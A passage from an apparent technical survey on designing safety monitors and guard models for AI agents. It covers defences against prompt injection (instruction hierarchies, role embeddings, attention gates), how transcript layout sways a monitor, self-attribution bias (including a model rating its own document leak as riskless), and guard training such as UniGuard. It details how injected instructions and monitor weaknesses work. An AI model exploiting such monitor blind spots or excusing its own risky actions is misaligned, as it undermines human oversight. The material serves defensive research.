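| Adapted role probe | Qwen3.6-35B | 0.822 | 0.631 |
| Adapted role probe | Gemma 4 26B | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Attention-based detector | Qwen3.6-35B | 0.949 | 0.691 |
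| Attention-based detector | Gemma 4 26B | 0.887 | 0.636 |

These results don't contradict those of Edelman and colleagues, who tested only impersonation and counted only attacks that worked at least once in eight attempts. Gupta and Tembey included other kinds of injection, and their probe measured resemblance to system text, not user text.

Both detectors in the table are better at finding successful attacks than failed ones. That makes sense if they measure the attack's influence on the model rather than its presence. Such a signal could be useful to a text monitor alongside the transcript. It could show which part of a tool output the agent seems to have taken for the user's words, which the monitor can't tell from the text alone. But it requires access to the agent's activations, so it isn't available to a developer who uses the agent through an ordinary API.

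### Training a model to rank its sources

Instruction-hierarchy training teaches a model which source to follow when instructions conflict. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent version from OpenAI that ranks roles much as the harmony format does, from system at the top to tool at the bottom.

Suppose *B* is the set of replies that are still acceptable, and *C*ᵢ is the set that would satisfy the instructions from role *i*. Starting with every possible reply and going down the ranking, the rule is

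*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ if at least one reply satisfies both, and otherwise *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁

If the system message forbids revealing a PIN, the model can still follow a user's request to reply in French. It ignores a request for the PIN, because no reply could satisfy both that request and the system message.

The training works as follows:

1. A language model writes a simple task with a high-priority instruction, such as a word that every reply must contain, and a short program that checks replies.
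2. An attacker model writes a lower-priority message meant to make the trained model break that instruction. It tries the message on the current version of the model and revises it.
3. The trained model answers the final message several times, and the program scores the answers.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the answers with high scores more likely.

The tasks are simple so that a failure reflects the conflict rather than the task's difficulty. A program does the scoring instead of a judge, because an attacker might persuade a judge to give a good score. Some tasks look forbidden but are allowed, so a model that refuses everything scores badly.

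GPT-5-Mini's average robustness rose from 84.1% to 94.1% across 16 tests, and from 63.8% to 88.2% against people who adapted their attacks. But the model became slightly less useful for chat, with its win rate against the older model o1 falling from 71% to 66%.

This training helps only if the model correctly identifies each text's role. If it mistakes a web page for a user message, following the hierarchy correctly means obeying the page. But Guo and colleagues found large gains against attacks that insert a fake system message, so the training also seems to help against some impersonation.

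But resistance to one kind of impersonation may not extend to another. Edelman and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B, which had failed completely on both misleading style and imitation markers. Training it on imitation markers did not protect it against misleading style. Training it on misleading style raised accuracy on a few kinds of imitation markers, to at most 36.2%, but did not protect it against imitations of Qwen's own markers.

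A small model built for the same study suggests why. After ordinary training, it identified speakers mostly by content. After training against misleading content, it relied on the markers instead but didn't learn to tell genuine ones from imitations.

When a monitor reads a conversation as one flattened transcript, an instruction hierarchy can't rank the user above a web page, because both are inside that transcript. The hierarchy can still rank the monitor's policy above the transcript if the two are in different messages.

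### Building the role into the model

A model can also receive the role as a separate signal, so that it doesn't have to infer the role from the text. The simplest way is to add a vector to the embedding of each token, which is the list of numbers that represents the token at the model's input. If token *x*ₜ has role *h*ₜ, its new embedding is

*E*(*x*ₜ) = *E*ₜₒₖₑₙ(*x*ₜ) + *E*ᵣₒₗₑ(*h*ₜ)

Adding a vector for the speaker's role to each token's embedding gives the same word a different representation in a user message than in a tool output. Researchers call these vectors segment embeddings or role embeddings.

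These signals are only as secure as the step that assigns them. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) combines role embeddings with special tokens for five priority levels, and determines each token's level by parsing the special tokens. If an attacker's text could produce those special tokens, the software would also give that text the wrong role embedding. It is safer for the application to pass the roles separately from the text.

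Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, take the role from the application and rotate the embeddings of data tokens instead of adding a vector. They split each embedding into pairs of numbers and turn each pair by 90 degrees:

(*a*, *b*) → (−*b*, *a*)

They then fine-tuned several models on ordinary instructions, without examples of attacks. On one set of injection tests, the average attack success rate was 4.9%, compared with 14.7% for models that had only special tokens and a prompt explaining which text was data. On another set, it was 28.1%, compared with 45.6%. Adding a learned vector made almost no difference on these tests.

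However, a signal added at the input may fade as the model processes the text. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) measured the difference between instructions and user text inside Llama 3.1 8B. It was 0.61 at the input, peaked at about 0.91 in layer 8 and then declined towards the last layer. This is a reason to apply the signal at every layer, though the result comes from one small model without role embeddings and doesn't show that separation is impossible.

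Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heads of Security*, do this through attention, the mechanism by which a model decides how much each earlier token influences the next one. The application marks each token as trusted, untrusted or part of the chat template. Each attention head, one of many parallel units that do this weighting, then learns a gate between 0 and 1 for each kind of token:

attention to token *j* ∝ exp(*score*ⱼ) × *gate*ⱼ

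If an attention head gives equal attention to a user's instruction and a planted one, applying a gate of 1 to the user's and 0.1 to the planted one cuts the planted instruction's share of attention from 50% to about 9%. Other heads can keep attending to the untrusted text, so the model can still summarise it.

Shilov and colleagues compared the gates with SecAlign, which puts data in its own message role and fine-tunes the model to follow the user's instructions rather than any in the data. The table shows the highest success rate of attacks trained to get past these models.

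| Defence | gpt-oss-20b | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 99% |
| SecAlign | 85% | 82% |
| Attention gates | 10% | 1% |

Using the probes from Ye and colleagues, the researchers also found that gpt-oss-20b often failed to recognise tool outputs as such, and that the gates largely corrected this. This supports the role-confusion account, but it doesn't prove that better role perception caused the added protection.

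Performance on ordinary tasks can drop. With no attack present, the share of tasks Llama completed on one agent benchmark fell from 33.7% to 18.3%. The rotation method did much worse in the same study, because gpt-oss-20b almost entirely lost the ability to call tools.

SecAlign cut Llama 3.3's accuracy from 56% to 16% on multiple-choice questions that came after five worked examples, often because the model answered one of the examples instead. With the gates, accuracy was 55%. Detection prompts often contain worked examples too, so a judge built on a SecAlign model might rate one of the examples by mistake.

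These methods change the model itself, so they can't be used with a judge behind an ordinary API. They also need more than two roles to be useful for a monitor, because marking the whole transcript as untrusted separates it from the policy but doesn't show which parts the user wrote.

Protecting a model from planted instructions can make it worse at reporting them. Shilov and colleagues asked gpt-oss-20b to summarise emails and flag any injected instructions. It flagged 11.0% of the instructions without the gates and 3.1% with the gates. When the researchers kept only the gates on heads that had learned to attend more to untrusted text, the rate rose to 28.2%. A monitor often has to report planted instructions that an agent could safely overlook, so a developer who builds a monitor on a hardened model should check that it still detects attacks.

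## Placing the transcript in the monitor's prompt

After choosing which parts of a transcript to show and how to label them, a developer can place the text in the monitor's prompt in two ways. The developer can *replay* the conversation by sending the monitor each message as a live chat turn in its original role, then adding a user turn that asks for a verdict. Or the developer can *quote* the conversation by putting the whole transcript inside one user message.

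Llama Guard's prompt quotes the conversation. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends a similar layout for its open-weight guard model, with the policy in the system message and the content to classify in a user message. Replaying the conversation as chat turns is tempting when a model checks its own work. After a coding agent writes a patch, for example, the software can ask it in the next turn whether the patch is safe.

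### What a live turn implies

In a replay, the chat template puts real special tokens around every message, which gives the monitor the best available signal of who wrote what. But those tokens make the monitor a participant in the conversation. According to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's models are designed to play only the assistant in a conversation. A monitor that receives another assistant's messages as live turns will therefore tend to treat them as its own.

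Replaying a transcript as live turns can also give instructions in it authority over the monitor. Under OpenAI's rules, a model should follow instructions in system, developer and user messages, while quoted text, assistant messages and tool outputs have no authority by default. If a user wrote "treat everything I ask for as approved", the monitor would receive that as an instruction in a replay, but only as evidence if the transcript were quoted. In a replay, the operator's system prompt also outranks the question put to the monitor, which arrives in a user turn. If that system prompt tells the assistant to discuss only email, the monitor might decline to give a verdict.

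Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, measured how much a user's reply can sway a model. They took multiple-choice questions on which two models disagreed and showed one model the other's reasoning, either as the user's reply to its answer or in a single prompt that contained both answers and asked which was more accurate. Seven of eight models switched answers more often when the reasoning came as a user's reply. The exception, GPT-4o-mini, switched more often when it compared the answers side by side. GPT-4.1 gave up correct answers 23.5% of the time after a user's reply and 13.4% of the time in the side-by-side comparison.

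### The same action in three places

A live turn can also make a model too generous toward its own actions. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested this with ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They asked for ratings in three formats:

- *Fresh context.* The action appears in a user turn of a new conversation.
- *Previous turn.* The action appears in an assistant turn, and the user then asks for a rating.
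- *Same turn.* The model produces the action and rates it in a single response.

The first coding test used SWE-bench, a collection of real software issues with tests that check whether a patch works. The researchers chose issues that a weaker model had failed to solve, so that the monitor would have many wrong patches to catch. The table shows how well GPT-5's ratings of its own patches separated the working ones from the failing ones.

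| Format | AUROC | Pairs ranked wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh context | 0.99 | 1 in 100 |
| Previous turn | 0.92 | 8 in 100 |
| Same turn | 0.89 | 11 in 100 |

AUROC measures how often GPT-5 rates the working patch higher in a pair of one working patch and one failing patch. GPT-5 raised its ratings of failing patches more than its ratings of working ones, so a new threshold can't fully restore the monitor's accuracy. If it had raised all its ratings by the same amount, the AUROC would have stayed the same, and a developer could have fixed the problem with a stricter threshold.

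For the second coding test, Khullar and colleagues planted comments in the code that prompted the model to write insecure patches, and kept only the cases where it wrote one. They asked the monitor whether to approve each patch. In one setting, the monitor was five times more likely to approve a patch that appeared as the model's own work. Because every patch in this set was insecure, the result shows that the monitor became more lenient, but not whether it also got worse at telling safe patches from unsafe ones. The SWE-bench result is better evidence on that question.

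Two other datasets covered computer use. One had 200 prepared situations, half of them phishing or scam emails. In the other, an assistant handles a company's email under threat of replacement and can leak confidential documents. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak's risk as 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context but as 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Large reversals in the other direction were five to ten times less common.

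### Telling the model who wrote it

Simply telling the model that it wrote the patch had little effect on its ratings. Khullar and colleagues tested this in a fresh context, with prompts that named the model itself, another model or nobody as the author. For any given model, the average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale.

*Labels, Sources and Routes* (Satla and Nagaraj, 2026) found a similarly small effect in a much larger set of responses. Across 40 model versions, the same answer scored 0.105 points higher on a seven-point scale when the prompt attributed it to the model itself rather than to another model. The paper also tested whether the label made models less likely to correct wrong answers. All 34 versions in that comparison corrected every wrong answer under both labels, so the test was too easy to reveal a difference.

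A developer probably can't cancel the bias by adding a sentence such as "another model wrote this" to a replayed conversation, since the stated author hardly matters. This is an inference, because Khullar and colleagues tested such sentences only in fresh contexts.

Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason longer about the risk of code didn't consistently reduce the bias either. The bias sometimes weakened, and the researchers suggest this happened because the extra text made the interaction less like one the model would have produced itself.

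### Why the bias is strongest on a model's own actions

In the coding tests, Khullar and colleagues had models rate each other's patches as well as their own. The bias toward inflated ratings was much weaker when the patch in the assistant turn came from a different model.

This rules out two simple explanations. If the fresh-context prompt merely sounded harsher, it would have lowered the ratings of everyone's patches. If GPT-5 missed its mistakes because it had the same blind spots when rating as when writing, it would also have missed them in a fresh context, but its AUROC there was 0.99.

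A more plausible explanation is that the model has two cues to authorship: the turn a message appears in and the text itself. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (Li, Li et al., 2026) provides evidence for the first. The study put the same text in an assistant, user or system message and compared the activations of 25 open-weight models. In 13 of them, the activations for the assistant version were distinct from those for the other two, even though the model had not necessarily written the text. Seven of those 13 could also identify their own messages when asked. The study did not ask for ratings of risk or quality, so it suggests a possible mechanism for the leniency but does not show that this mechanism causes it.

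The second cue to authorship is the text itself. Khullar and colleagues cite earlier findings that GPT-4 can recognise its own writing and that judges favour text they find predictable, as a model's own output tends to be. When a patch appears in an assistant turn, the two cues agree if the model really wrote it and conflict if another model did. Khullar and colleagues think models recognise their own actions in some way, but leave the mechanism to future work.

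*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) shows a related weakness in most of the models it tested, which were worse at correcting errors in their own output than errors that came from outside. Prompting a model to continue with a word such as "But" or "However" often led it to correct the error, so in those cases the model had the necessary knowledge but hadn't used it.

### Why fixed examples miss it

Developers usually test a monitor on a fixed set of recorded actions, because they can label the set once and reuse it. Those actions mostly come from other models or from people, so the test removes one of the two cues. Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches in the previous-turn format with an AUROC of 0.99. A developer who saw only this result would conclude that a follow-up question works as well as a fresh context.

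The developer could also choose the wrong threshold. Suppose failing patches in the fixed set get an average rating of 3 and working ones get 8, so the developer blocks everything below 5. If the agent usually gives its own failing patches a 6, the monitor will let most of them through, and the developer could not have predicted this from the test.

Fixed examples can reveal the bias, but they can also suggest the opposite. In the prepared computer-use situations, ratings became more lenient even though the rating models had not produced the actions. But when essays the models had not written appeared as their own, only three of the ten models became more lenient on average, and Gemma 3 became stricter by 2.4 points out of ten. A reliable test therefore has to include actions the model has just generated itself.

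These experiments used short, simple tasks. Khullar and colleagues did not study long agent sessions, where the risky action may be many turns back or the software may have condensed the history. The size of the effect in such sessions is unknown.

### How much a fresh context helps

Khullar and colleagues recommend moving the transcript and the action into a new context. The same model can still be the monitor, since GPT-5 judged its own patches very well in a new context.

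However, a smaller experiment in *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) found less benefit. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation text, with five errors planted in each, and then reviewed them either in a fresh session or in the session that had produced them.

| Review | F1 |
|---|---|
| Fresh session, finished work only | 28.6% |
| Fresh session, with the original request | 23.8% |
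| Same session, first review | 27.1% |
| Same session, second review | 21.7% |

A fresh review was clearly better than a second review in the same session, but its lead over a first review could easily be due to chance. The first version of Song's paper reported that lead as significant, but it was no longer significant after Song excluded one run whose records could not be verified.

The two studies are compatible. Song planted the errors, so they weren't mistakes the model had made itself, and Khullar and colleagues found little bias on such material in their coding tests. All four reviews also missed more than 70% of the errors. When reviews miss that many, the model's ability to find errors matters more than where the text appears.

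### A guard that joined the conversation

A monitor can take on the wrong role even if it didn't produce any of the transcript. Parloa sells AI agents that handle customer-service calls, and it uses a guard model to check each conversation for manipulation. *Inside Conversation Defense* (Luque Pérez, 2026) reports that when Parloa replayed the calls to the guard as live turns, the guard started acting as the customer-service agent. This happened because the layout prompted it to continue the conversation instead of judging it.

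Parloa then put its instructions and the whole transcript into one message. Parloa reports that this reduced spurious content-filter triggers by 71% and latency by 46% without changing the model. Luque Pérez doesn't explain why responses got faster, but a guard that gives a verdict presumably writes less than one that answers the caller.

This is one company's report on its own product, and it doesn't include detection rates for the two layouts. The 71% refers to false alarms, so it doesn't show how many more attacks the guard caught. Parloa's final system had a recall of 91.2% and a precision of 97.4% on 1,803 labelled conversations, but by then the company had also changed the prompt and the transcript format.

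Parloa also found a way to keep some of the role information that quoting loses. Its software wraps each turn in XML tags that label it as trusted or untrusted, and escapes any tags in the caller's words. For example, if a caller falsely claims that a supervisor has already verified their identity and asks for the full Social Security number on file, the guard can compare this untrusted claim with the trusted record, which shows no verification. Parloa reports that the detection rate for attempts to switch roles was 11.6 percentage points higher with this format than with plain JSON.

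Parloa labels the agent's replies as trusted, so if a caller persuades the agent to state falsely that verification is complete, that statement becomes part of the trusted record. This may be acceptable for a guard that protects the agent from callers, but a monitor that has to catch the agent's own misconduct should not use the same labels.

Quoting the transcript also doesn't guarantee that a guard model will classify it. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that two guard models answered harmful prompts instead of classifying them, in 13.6% and 11.1% of their responses.

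### The email session in both layouts

The layout changes how the monitor receives each part of the email session.

| Part of the session | Replayed as live turns | Quoted in one user message |
|---|---|---|
| Company's rules | A system message that outranks the monitor's question | Text to compare the action with |
| User's request | An instruction to the monitor | Evidence of what the user wanted |
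| Planted sentence | Inside a real tool message | Inside a passage with a written label |
| Proposed email | The monitor's own latest action | Another system's action |
| Likely continuation | Finishing the task | Giving a verdict |

The replay gives the monitor good evidence that the outside address came from a tool and not from the user. But it also makes the monitor appear to have just made the call to send the email. If the monitor is the same model as the agent, it did write that call, and this is the case in which Khullar and colleagues found the strongest bias. The monitor may rate the email as safe, or skip the verdict and tell the user that the summary is on its way.

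In the quoted version, the monitor reads about an assistant that was asked to email Ruth and is about to write to an address found only on a web page. Nothing suggests that the monitor chose the address or has to finish the task. But a page that imitates a user message could make the address look authorised, as it could in any flattened transcript.

Quoting the transcript is usually better than replaying it. A developer can limit forgery in a quoted transcript with escaping and structured labels, but has no comparable remedy for self-attribution bias in a replay.

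A developer could also try to combine the two layouts by sending each entry as a separate user message. Real tokens would then separate the entries, and none would look like the monitor's own words. But the web page would gain the authority of a user message, which the planted sentence needs in order to work.

### The price of a second copy

The main practical argument for replaying is that it takes less compute. When an agent answers a follow-up question, the software can reuse the computations stored for the conversation, whereas a monitor with a fresh prompt has to process the transcript again.

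The difference is smaller than it first appears if the monitor also stores its computations, which works as long as new text goes at the end of its prompt. Suppose a session grows evenly to *T* tokens over *k* checks, and each check adds a question of *q* tokens. The number of newly processed tokens is then

- *kq* for follow-up questions to the agent,
- *T* + *kq* for a quoted transcript with stored computations,
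- *T*(*k* + 1)/2 + *kq* for a quoted transcript that the monitor rereads every time.

For a 30,000-token transcript and 20 evenly spaced checks with 200-token questions, the monitor processes 4,000 tokens if it has to read only the questions, 34,000 if it also reads the transcript once, and 319,000 if it rereads the transcript so far at every check. Most of the avoidable processing therefore comes from rereading the transcript rather than from quoting it.

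Asking the agent a follow-up question takes little compute and can still be useful as an extra check. The bias mostly makes a model underrate the risk of its own actions, so if the agent reports a problem with something it has just done, the software should take the report seriously. But a report of no problem shouldn't exempt the action from review in a fresh context.

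## Training a monitor on several formats

A well-chosen layout doesn't help much if a guard model's training data contained nothing like the text it receives. Many guard models learned from single prompts and replies. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested several of these models on 1,000 synthetic agent runs, about half of them unsafe. Llama Guard 3 flagged 3.8% of the unsafe runs and Qwen3Guard flagged 0.4%. Retraining on other formats is one remedy, but Kim's guards for compressed conversations showed a retrained guard can still depend heavily on formatting details such as bullets or numbers.

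### Why a new format defeats a guard

A harmful prompt usually contains harmful words, but an agent's log may not. In one example from Pham and colleagues, a user asks an agent to delete old presentation files, and it deletes every presentation in the folder, including a recent draft. The log contains only ordinary text, so a guard that checks for dangerous topics misses the harm, which lies in the mismatch between the request and the command.

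The guard's own prompt can also cause misses. Li and colleagues used each guard's official prompt where they could, and the prompts for Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard limit the verdict to the last message. An agent's last message is often a harmless report that the job is done, so the prompt partly explains the near-zero recall. A better prompt might raise recall without retraining.

The exchange-by-exchange tests in *AgentDoG* avoid this problem, but their final verdict counts only exchanges between the user and the agent. A guard's objection to how the agent reacts to a tool's output therefore doesn't affect the score.

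### UniGuard's six dimensions

In October 2026, Pham and colleagues published UniGuard, an attempt to train one small guard for many formats. The table describes the email session using UniGuard's six dimensions of a view.

| Dimension | What it specifies | Possible values in the email session |
|---|---|---|
| Target | What the guard has to judge | The user's request, or the agent's behaviour |
| Interaction structure | How the exchange is organised | A single message, or a run with tool calls |
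| Agency structure | Who acts | One agent, or a planner and an executor |
| Context span | How much of the record the guard gets | The proposed email, or all six entries |
| Policy | Which rules apply | A fixed list of harms, or the company's rule about recipients |
| Serialisation schema | How software writes the record as text | A chat transcript, or a JSON tool log |

A view can be new to a guard in any of these dimensions. Pham and colleagues distinguish a new family (a guard trained on prompts is given an agent log) from a new schema within a known family (a guard trained on agent logs is given logs from different software). A new policy or a new combination of known properties also counts as a new view.

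UniGuard's tests support a narrower claim than "unseen format" suggests. Its training data includes agent logs, so its test on agent logs uses a new schema within a format family it was trained on. Its other two tests involve new policies.

### One thousand cases in five formats

Pham and colleagues built the training data in three steps:

1. They took prompts and replies from four public safety datasets, had a language model score each example for clarity and difficulty, and sampled 1,000 cases across those scores.
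2. They kept the original prompt of each case, and the reply if there was one.
3. They had a language model with its refusals removed write conversations, agent logs and logs of several agents working together. Each had an assigned failure type, such as trusting a tool's output too much.

| Format | Examples | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| User prompt | 1,000 | 53 |
| Assistant reply | 496 | 130 |
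| Conversation | 1,000 | 275 |
| Agent log | 3,992 | 1,000 |
| Multi-agent log | 1,994 | 1,042 |

Another table in the paper counts 2,000 conversations. Either way, most of the data consists of agent logs.

The versions of a single "case" can differ in more than format. One source example is a safe reply to a question about giving a good presentation at work. Its other versions include an agent that deletes the presentation files, a team of agents that ignores a confidentiality flag while preparing slides, and a conversation in which the assistant advises a founder to hide evidence of bias from investors. All three are unsafe and share little with the source except the topic. The generator's instructions require a new safety case and forbid copying the source.

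UniGuard isn't trained on the same transcript written in five ways. Its training data can't be used to measure a flip rate, because the correct verdict often differs between versions of the same case.

### Three losses

UniGuard starts from Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, a guard model with 0.6 billion parameters. It takes a weighted average of the model's vectors for all tokens, and a linear classifier turns that average into probabilities for "safe" and "unsafe". Training minimises the sum of three losses.

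*Classification.* If *p*ᵢ(*y*ᵢ) is the probability the model gives to the correct label of example *i*, then

*L*_class = −average of log *p*ᵢ(*y*ᵢ)

*Contrast.* A small extra network turns each example into a vector *z*ᵢ with 256 numbers and length 1. The similarity of two examples is *s*ᵢⱼ = (*z*ᵢ·*z*ⱼ)/0.07. For an example *i* and a partner *j* from the same case with the same label, the loss is

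*L*_contrast = −log [exp(*s*ᵢⱼ) / Σₐ exp(*s*ᵢₐ)]

where the sum runs over the other examples in the batch. The loss falls when the partners move closer together and everything else moves away. Dividing by 0.07 magnifies small differences, so an example whose vector product with *z*ᵢ is 0.8 counts about 17 times as much as one at 0.6. Two unrelated unsafe cases also push each other apart, because only examples from the same case count as partners.

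*Calibration.* Developers often use a guard's confidence to decide whether to block, pass or send a case to a reviewer, which works only if the confidence matches the guard's accuracy. Let *c* be the model's confidence in its own verdict on an example, and *r* the average probability it gives the correct label on that example's partners. Then

*L*_cal = 0.2 × max(0, *c* − *r* − 0.05)² + 0.1 × max(0, *r* − *c* − 0.05)²

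averaged over the batch. The first term penalises overconfidence and the second penalises underconfidence at half the weight.

Suppose the model gives the correct label a probability of 95% on an agent log but only 60% on the partner conversation. The excess is 0.95 − 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.30, and the penalty is 0.2 × 0.30² = 0.018. If the two probabilities are reversed, the penalty is 0.1 × 0.30² = 0.009. There is no penalty if they differ by less than 0.05.

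The total is

*L* = *L*_class + 0.3 × *L*_contrast + *L*_cal

Each batch contains 16 pairs, so *r* normally comes from a single partner. The calibration weights are also small. When the model is right, the classification loss rewards extra confidence with a slope of at least 1, while the calibration loss opposes it with a slope of at most 0.38. The formula alone wouldn't stop the model from becoming fully confident on its training data, so this term's large measured effect is surprising.

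### Results on unfamiliar formats

Pham and colleagues used ATBench and two tests of compliance with written rules. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (Wen, Mo and colleagues, 2025) introduces PolicyGuardBench, which pairs a web agent's actions with a rule. Some violations build up over several steps, as when a shopping agent adds items that together exceed a budget. *DynaGuard* (2025) introduces DynaBench, which contains dialogues with up to 91 custom rules, some of which require counting how often a user has said a certain word.

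They measured confidence with the expected calibration error, which sorts verdicts into groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

calibration error = Σ_b (*n*_b/*n*) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where group *b* has *n*_b of the *n* verdicts. If a guard is 90% confident on one group but right only 60% of the time, that group's gap is 30 points.

The table shows F1 in percent, with the calibration error in brackets.

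| Guard | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-0.6B, UniGuard's base | 9.8 (49.2) | 4.3 (41.4) | 56.7 (39.5) |
| Llama Guard 3 | 7.3 (38.9) | 59.5 (32.3) | 13.2 (41.3) |
| AgentDoG, for agent logs | 71.1 (33.6) | 60.6 (46.3) | 65.9 (44.7) |
| PolicyGuard, for web-agent rules | 7.1 (45.0) | 87.6 (15.2) | 72.0 (8.2) |
| DynaGuard, for custom rules | 60.5 (22.0) | 59.3 (45.7) | 75.5 (19.4) |
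| UniGuard | 66.4 (7.9) | 64.8 (10.0) | 74.9 (5.9) |
| Flagging every case | 66.4 | 59.5 | 65.9 |

UniGuard's F1 was on average 45.12 points higher than its base model's, and its calibration error was 35.41 points lower. The specialised guards did worse outside their own formats. PolicyGuard fell the furthest, from 87.6 on its own benchmark to 7.1 on ATBench.

The last row, which follows from the composition of the benchmarks, makes the gain much less impressive. A rule that flags everything has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to *b*, the share of cases that are harmful, so its F1 is 2*b*/(1 + *b*). In these benchmarks *b* is between 42% and 50%, which gives an F1 between 0.59 and 0.67. Flagging everything would have raised the base model's average F1 by about 40 points without any training.

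On ATBench, UniGuard's F1 is exactly what this rule would score. The F1 scores of AgentDoG on DynaBench and Llama Guard 3 on PolicyGuardBench are also almost exactly what the rule would score on those benchmarks.

That doesn't prove UniGuard flags everything, since a precision and recall of 66.4% each would give the same F1. Pham and colleagues don't report precision, recall or accuracy. The low calibration error doesn't settle the question either, because a guard that gave every ATBench run a 50% chance of being unsafe would be almost perfectly calibrated but couldn't tell safe runs from unsafe ones.

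There is some evidence that UniGuard can tell safe runs from unsafe ones. Its F1 rose to 75.0 when it judged only the 73% of ATBench runs on which it was most confident, which wouldn't happen if its confidence were unrelated to the labels. Its DynaBench score is also close to DynaGuard's and clearly above what a monitor would get by flagging everything.

These results would be much easier to interpret with precision or recall figures. *AdaGuard* (2026), which introduces another guard for custom rules, reports both recall and F1 on DynaBench. Its larger model catches 74.9% of violations, compared with 68.9% for a larger version of DynaGuard, although DynaGuard has the higher F1.

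ATBench is also more similar to UniGuard's training data than its log format suggests. The benchmark divides unsafe runs into 14 failure types, and UniGuard's generator used the same 14 types, worded differently. Language models wrote both sets of runs, so the result may not carry over to logs from real agents.

On eight ordinary tests of prompts and replies, UniGuard scored an average of 0.35 F1 points lower than its base model, and its calibration error hardly changed. This is encouraging for a developer who wants to add formats without losing accuracy on the old ones, but four of the six datasets behind these tests also supplied the training cases.

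### Which loss matters

Pham and colleagues identified the source of the gain through ablations, leaving out one loss at a time. The results are averages over the three benchmarks.

| Training | F1 | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None (the base model) | 23.6 | 43.4 |
| Classification only | 55.7 | 32.8 |
| Classification and calibration | 48.2 | 8.4 |
| Classification and contrast | 69.2 | 30.0 |
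| All three | 68.7 | 7.9 |

Ordinary training on the new data accounts for 32 of the 45 points gained in F1, and the contrastive loss accounts for the other 13 or so. Flagging more cases raises F1 on these benchmarks, so some of both gains may come only from flagging more often. The calibration loss accounts for about 22 points of the 35-point drop in calibration error, but it lowers F1 by 7.5 points when used without the contrastive loss. The figures have no error bars, so smaller differences may be noise.

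Replacing the contrastive loss with a simpler one that only pushes the partners' predicted probabilities together gave scores within 0.7 points of UniGuard's on every benchmark. A loss that pulls each example towards the average of all examples with the same label scored 17 to 21 points lower than UniGuard, perhaps because unsafe cases differ too much to share one average. Removing one of the two kinds of agent log from the training data lowered scores by about four points on ATBench and PolicyGuardBench, while removing prompts, replies or conversations lowered scores by less than half a point. Pham and colleagues never removed both kinds of agent log at once, so the experiment doesn't show how a guard trained without any agent logs would perform.

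They also trained versions with four and eight billion parameters, which scored within about one point of the small one. The method therefore works at more than one model size, but all three versions were trained from Qwen3Guard models.

Calibration mattered most in practice for deciding which cases to send to reviewers. The researchers chose a confidence threshold that let the guard classify at least 80% of cases in their development data without a reviewer. On ATBench, UniGuard then classified 73% of cases without a reviewer. Without the calibration loss, it classified only 34%, though its F1 on those cases was higher (87.5).

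A developer can get much of this benefit without changing the guard's training. Thermometer, a small model that learns to rescale another model's confidence, reduced the average calibration error to 10.3.

None of these tests includes an attacker who tries to mislead the guard. An attacker who can choose the format would look for the one the guard handles worst, and average scores on three fixed benchmarks don't measure its performance in that worst case. Pham and colleagues don't claim the guard is robust to new domains, tools or policies.

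### Telling the guard which format it has

*AprielGuard* (2025) also mixes formats, but the guard's instructions change with the format. ServiceNow, a business software company, trained this eight-billion-parameter guard on about 328,000 synthetic examples of standalone text, conversations and agent workflows. Inputs can be up to 32,000 tokens long.

In a conversation, the guard checks the assistant's reply for harmful content and the user's message for attacks. It receives everything else, including agent workflows, as a single block and checks the whole block for both harmful content and attacks. This lets a developer keep one model and state the target explicitly. But a planted instruction in an agent workflow is an attack even if the agent ignores it, so an attack flag doesn't show that the agent did anything wrong.

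ServiceNow reports that AprielGuard outperforms Llama Guard and IBM's Granite Guardian, especially on multi-step cases. The guards also differ in training data and categories, so the comparison can't isolate the benefit of mixing formats. The published counts don't separate agent workflows from other standalone text.

### Training on real agent runs

Several 2026 guards are trained on logs from real agent runs rather than logs invented by a language model. *BraveGuard* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses only one training format, logs from the computer-use agent OpenClaw. It tests the guard on an earlier, 500-run release of ATBench without converting the logs, and reports 86.4% accuracy, compared with 55.3% for Qwen3Guard without this training.

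About half of those runs are unsafe, so a monitor that flagged everything would be only about 50% accurate. BraveGuard's result is therefore better evidence of transfer to a new log format than UniGuard's F1 on ATBench, and it suggests that training on one agent format may teach a monitor a lot about others. The two scores aren't comparable, though, because the earlier release is much easier. GPT-5.2 scored 90.0% on it and 69.0% on the current one.

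BraveGuard's main result is harder to interpret because most runs in the test are unsafe. On AgentHazard, a set of harmful tasks split into plausible steps, training raised Qwen3Guard's recall from 1% to 91% when GPT-5.5 ran the agent. When Gemini 3.1 Pro ran it, the published rates imply that about 93% of runs were unsafe, so flagging every run would give about 93% accuracy, compared with BraveGuard's 90.5%.

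*AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) made it harder for a guard to rely on such shortcuts. The researchers executed tool calls under custom policies and recorded the outcomes. Every violation in their data uses a tool that the policy permits, so a guard has to check the arguments and the context. Their trained guard reduced successful attacks by 40% to 44% compared with only putting the policy in the agent's prompt, and it rejected fewer harmless calls.

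### Converting every log to one format

A developer can also convert all logs to a common format before the guard reads them. Feng, Lin and colleagues did this in *HazardAuditor* (2026) for four agents: Claude Code, Codex, Hermes and OpenClaw. Their software turns each log into a sequence of user messages, agent messages, tool calls and observations. They tested the guard on 100 safe and 100 unsafe runs from each agent. The table shows the guard's accuracy.

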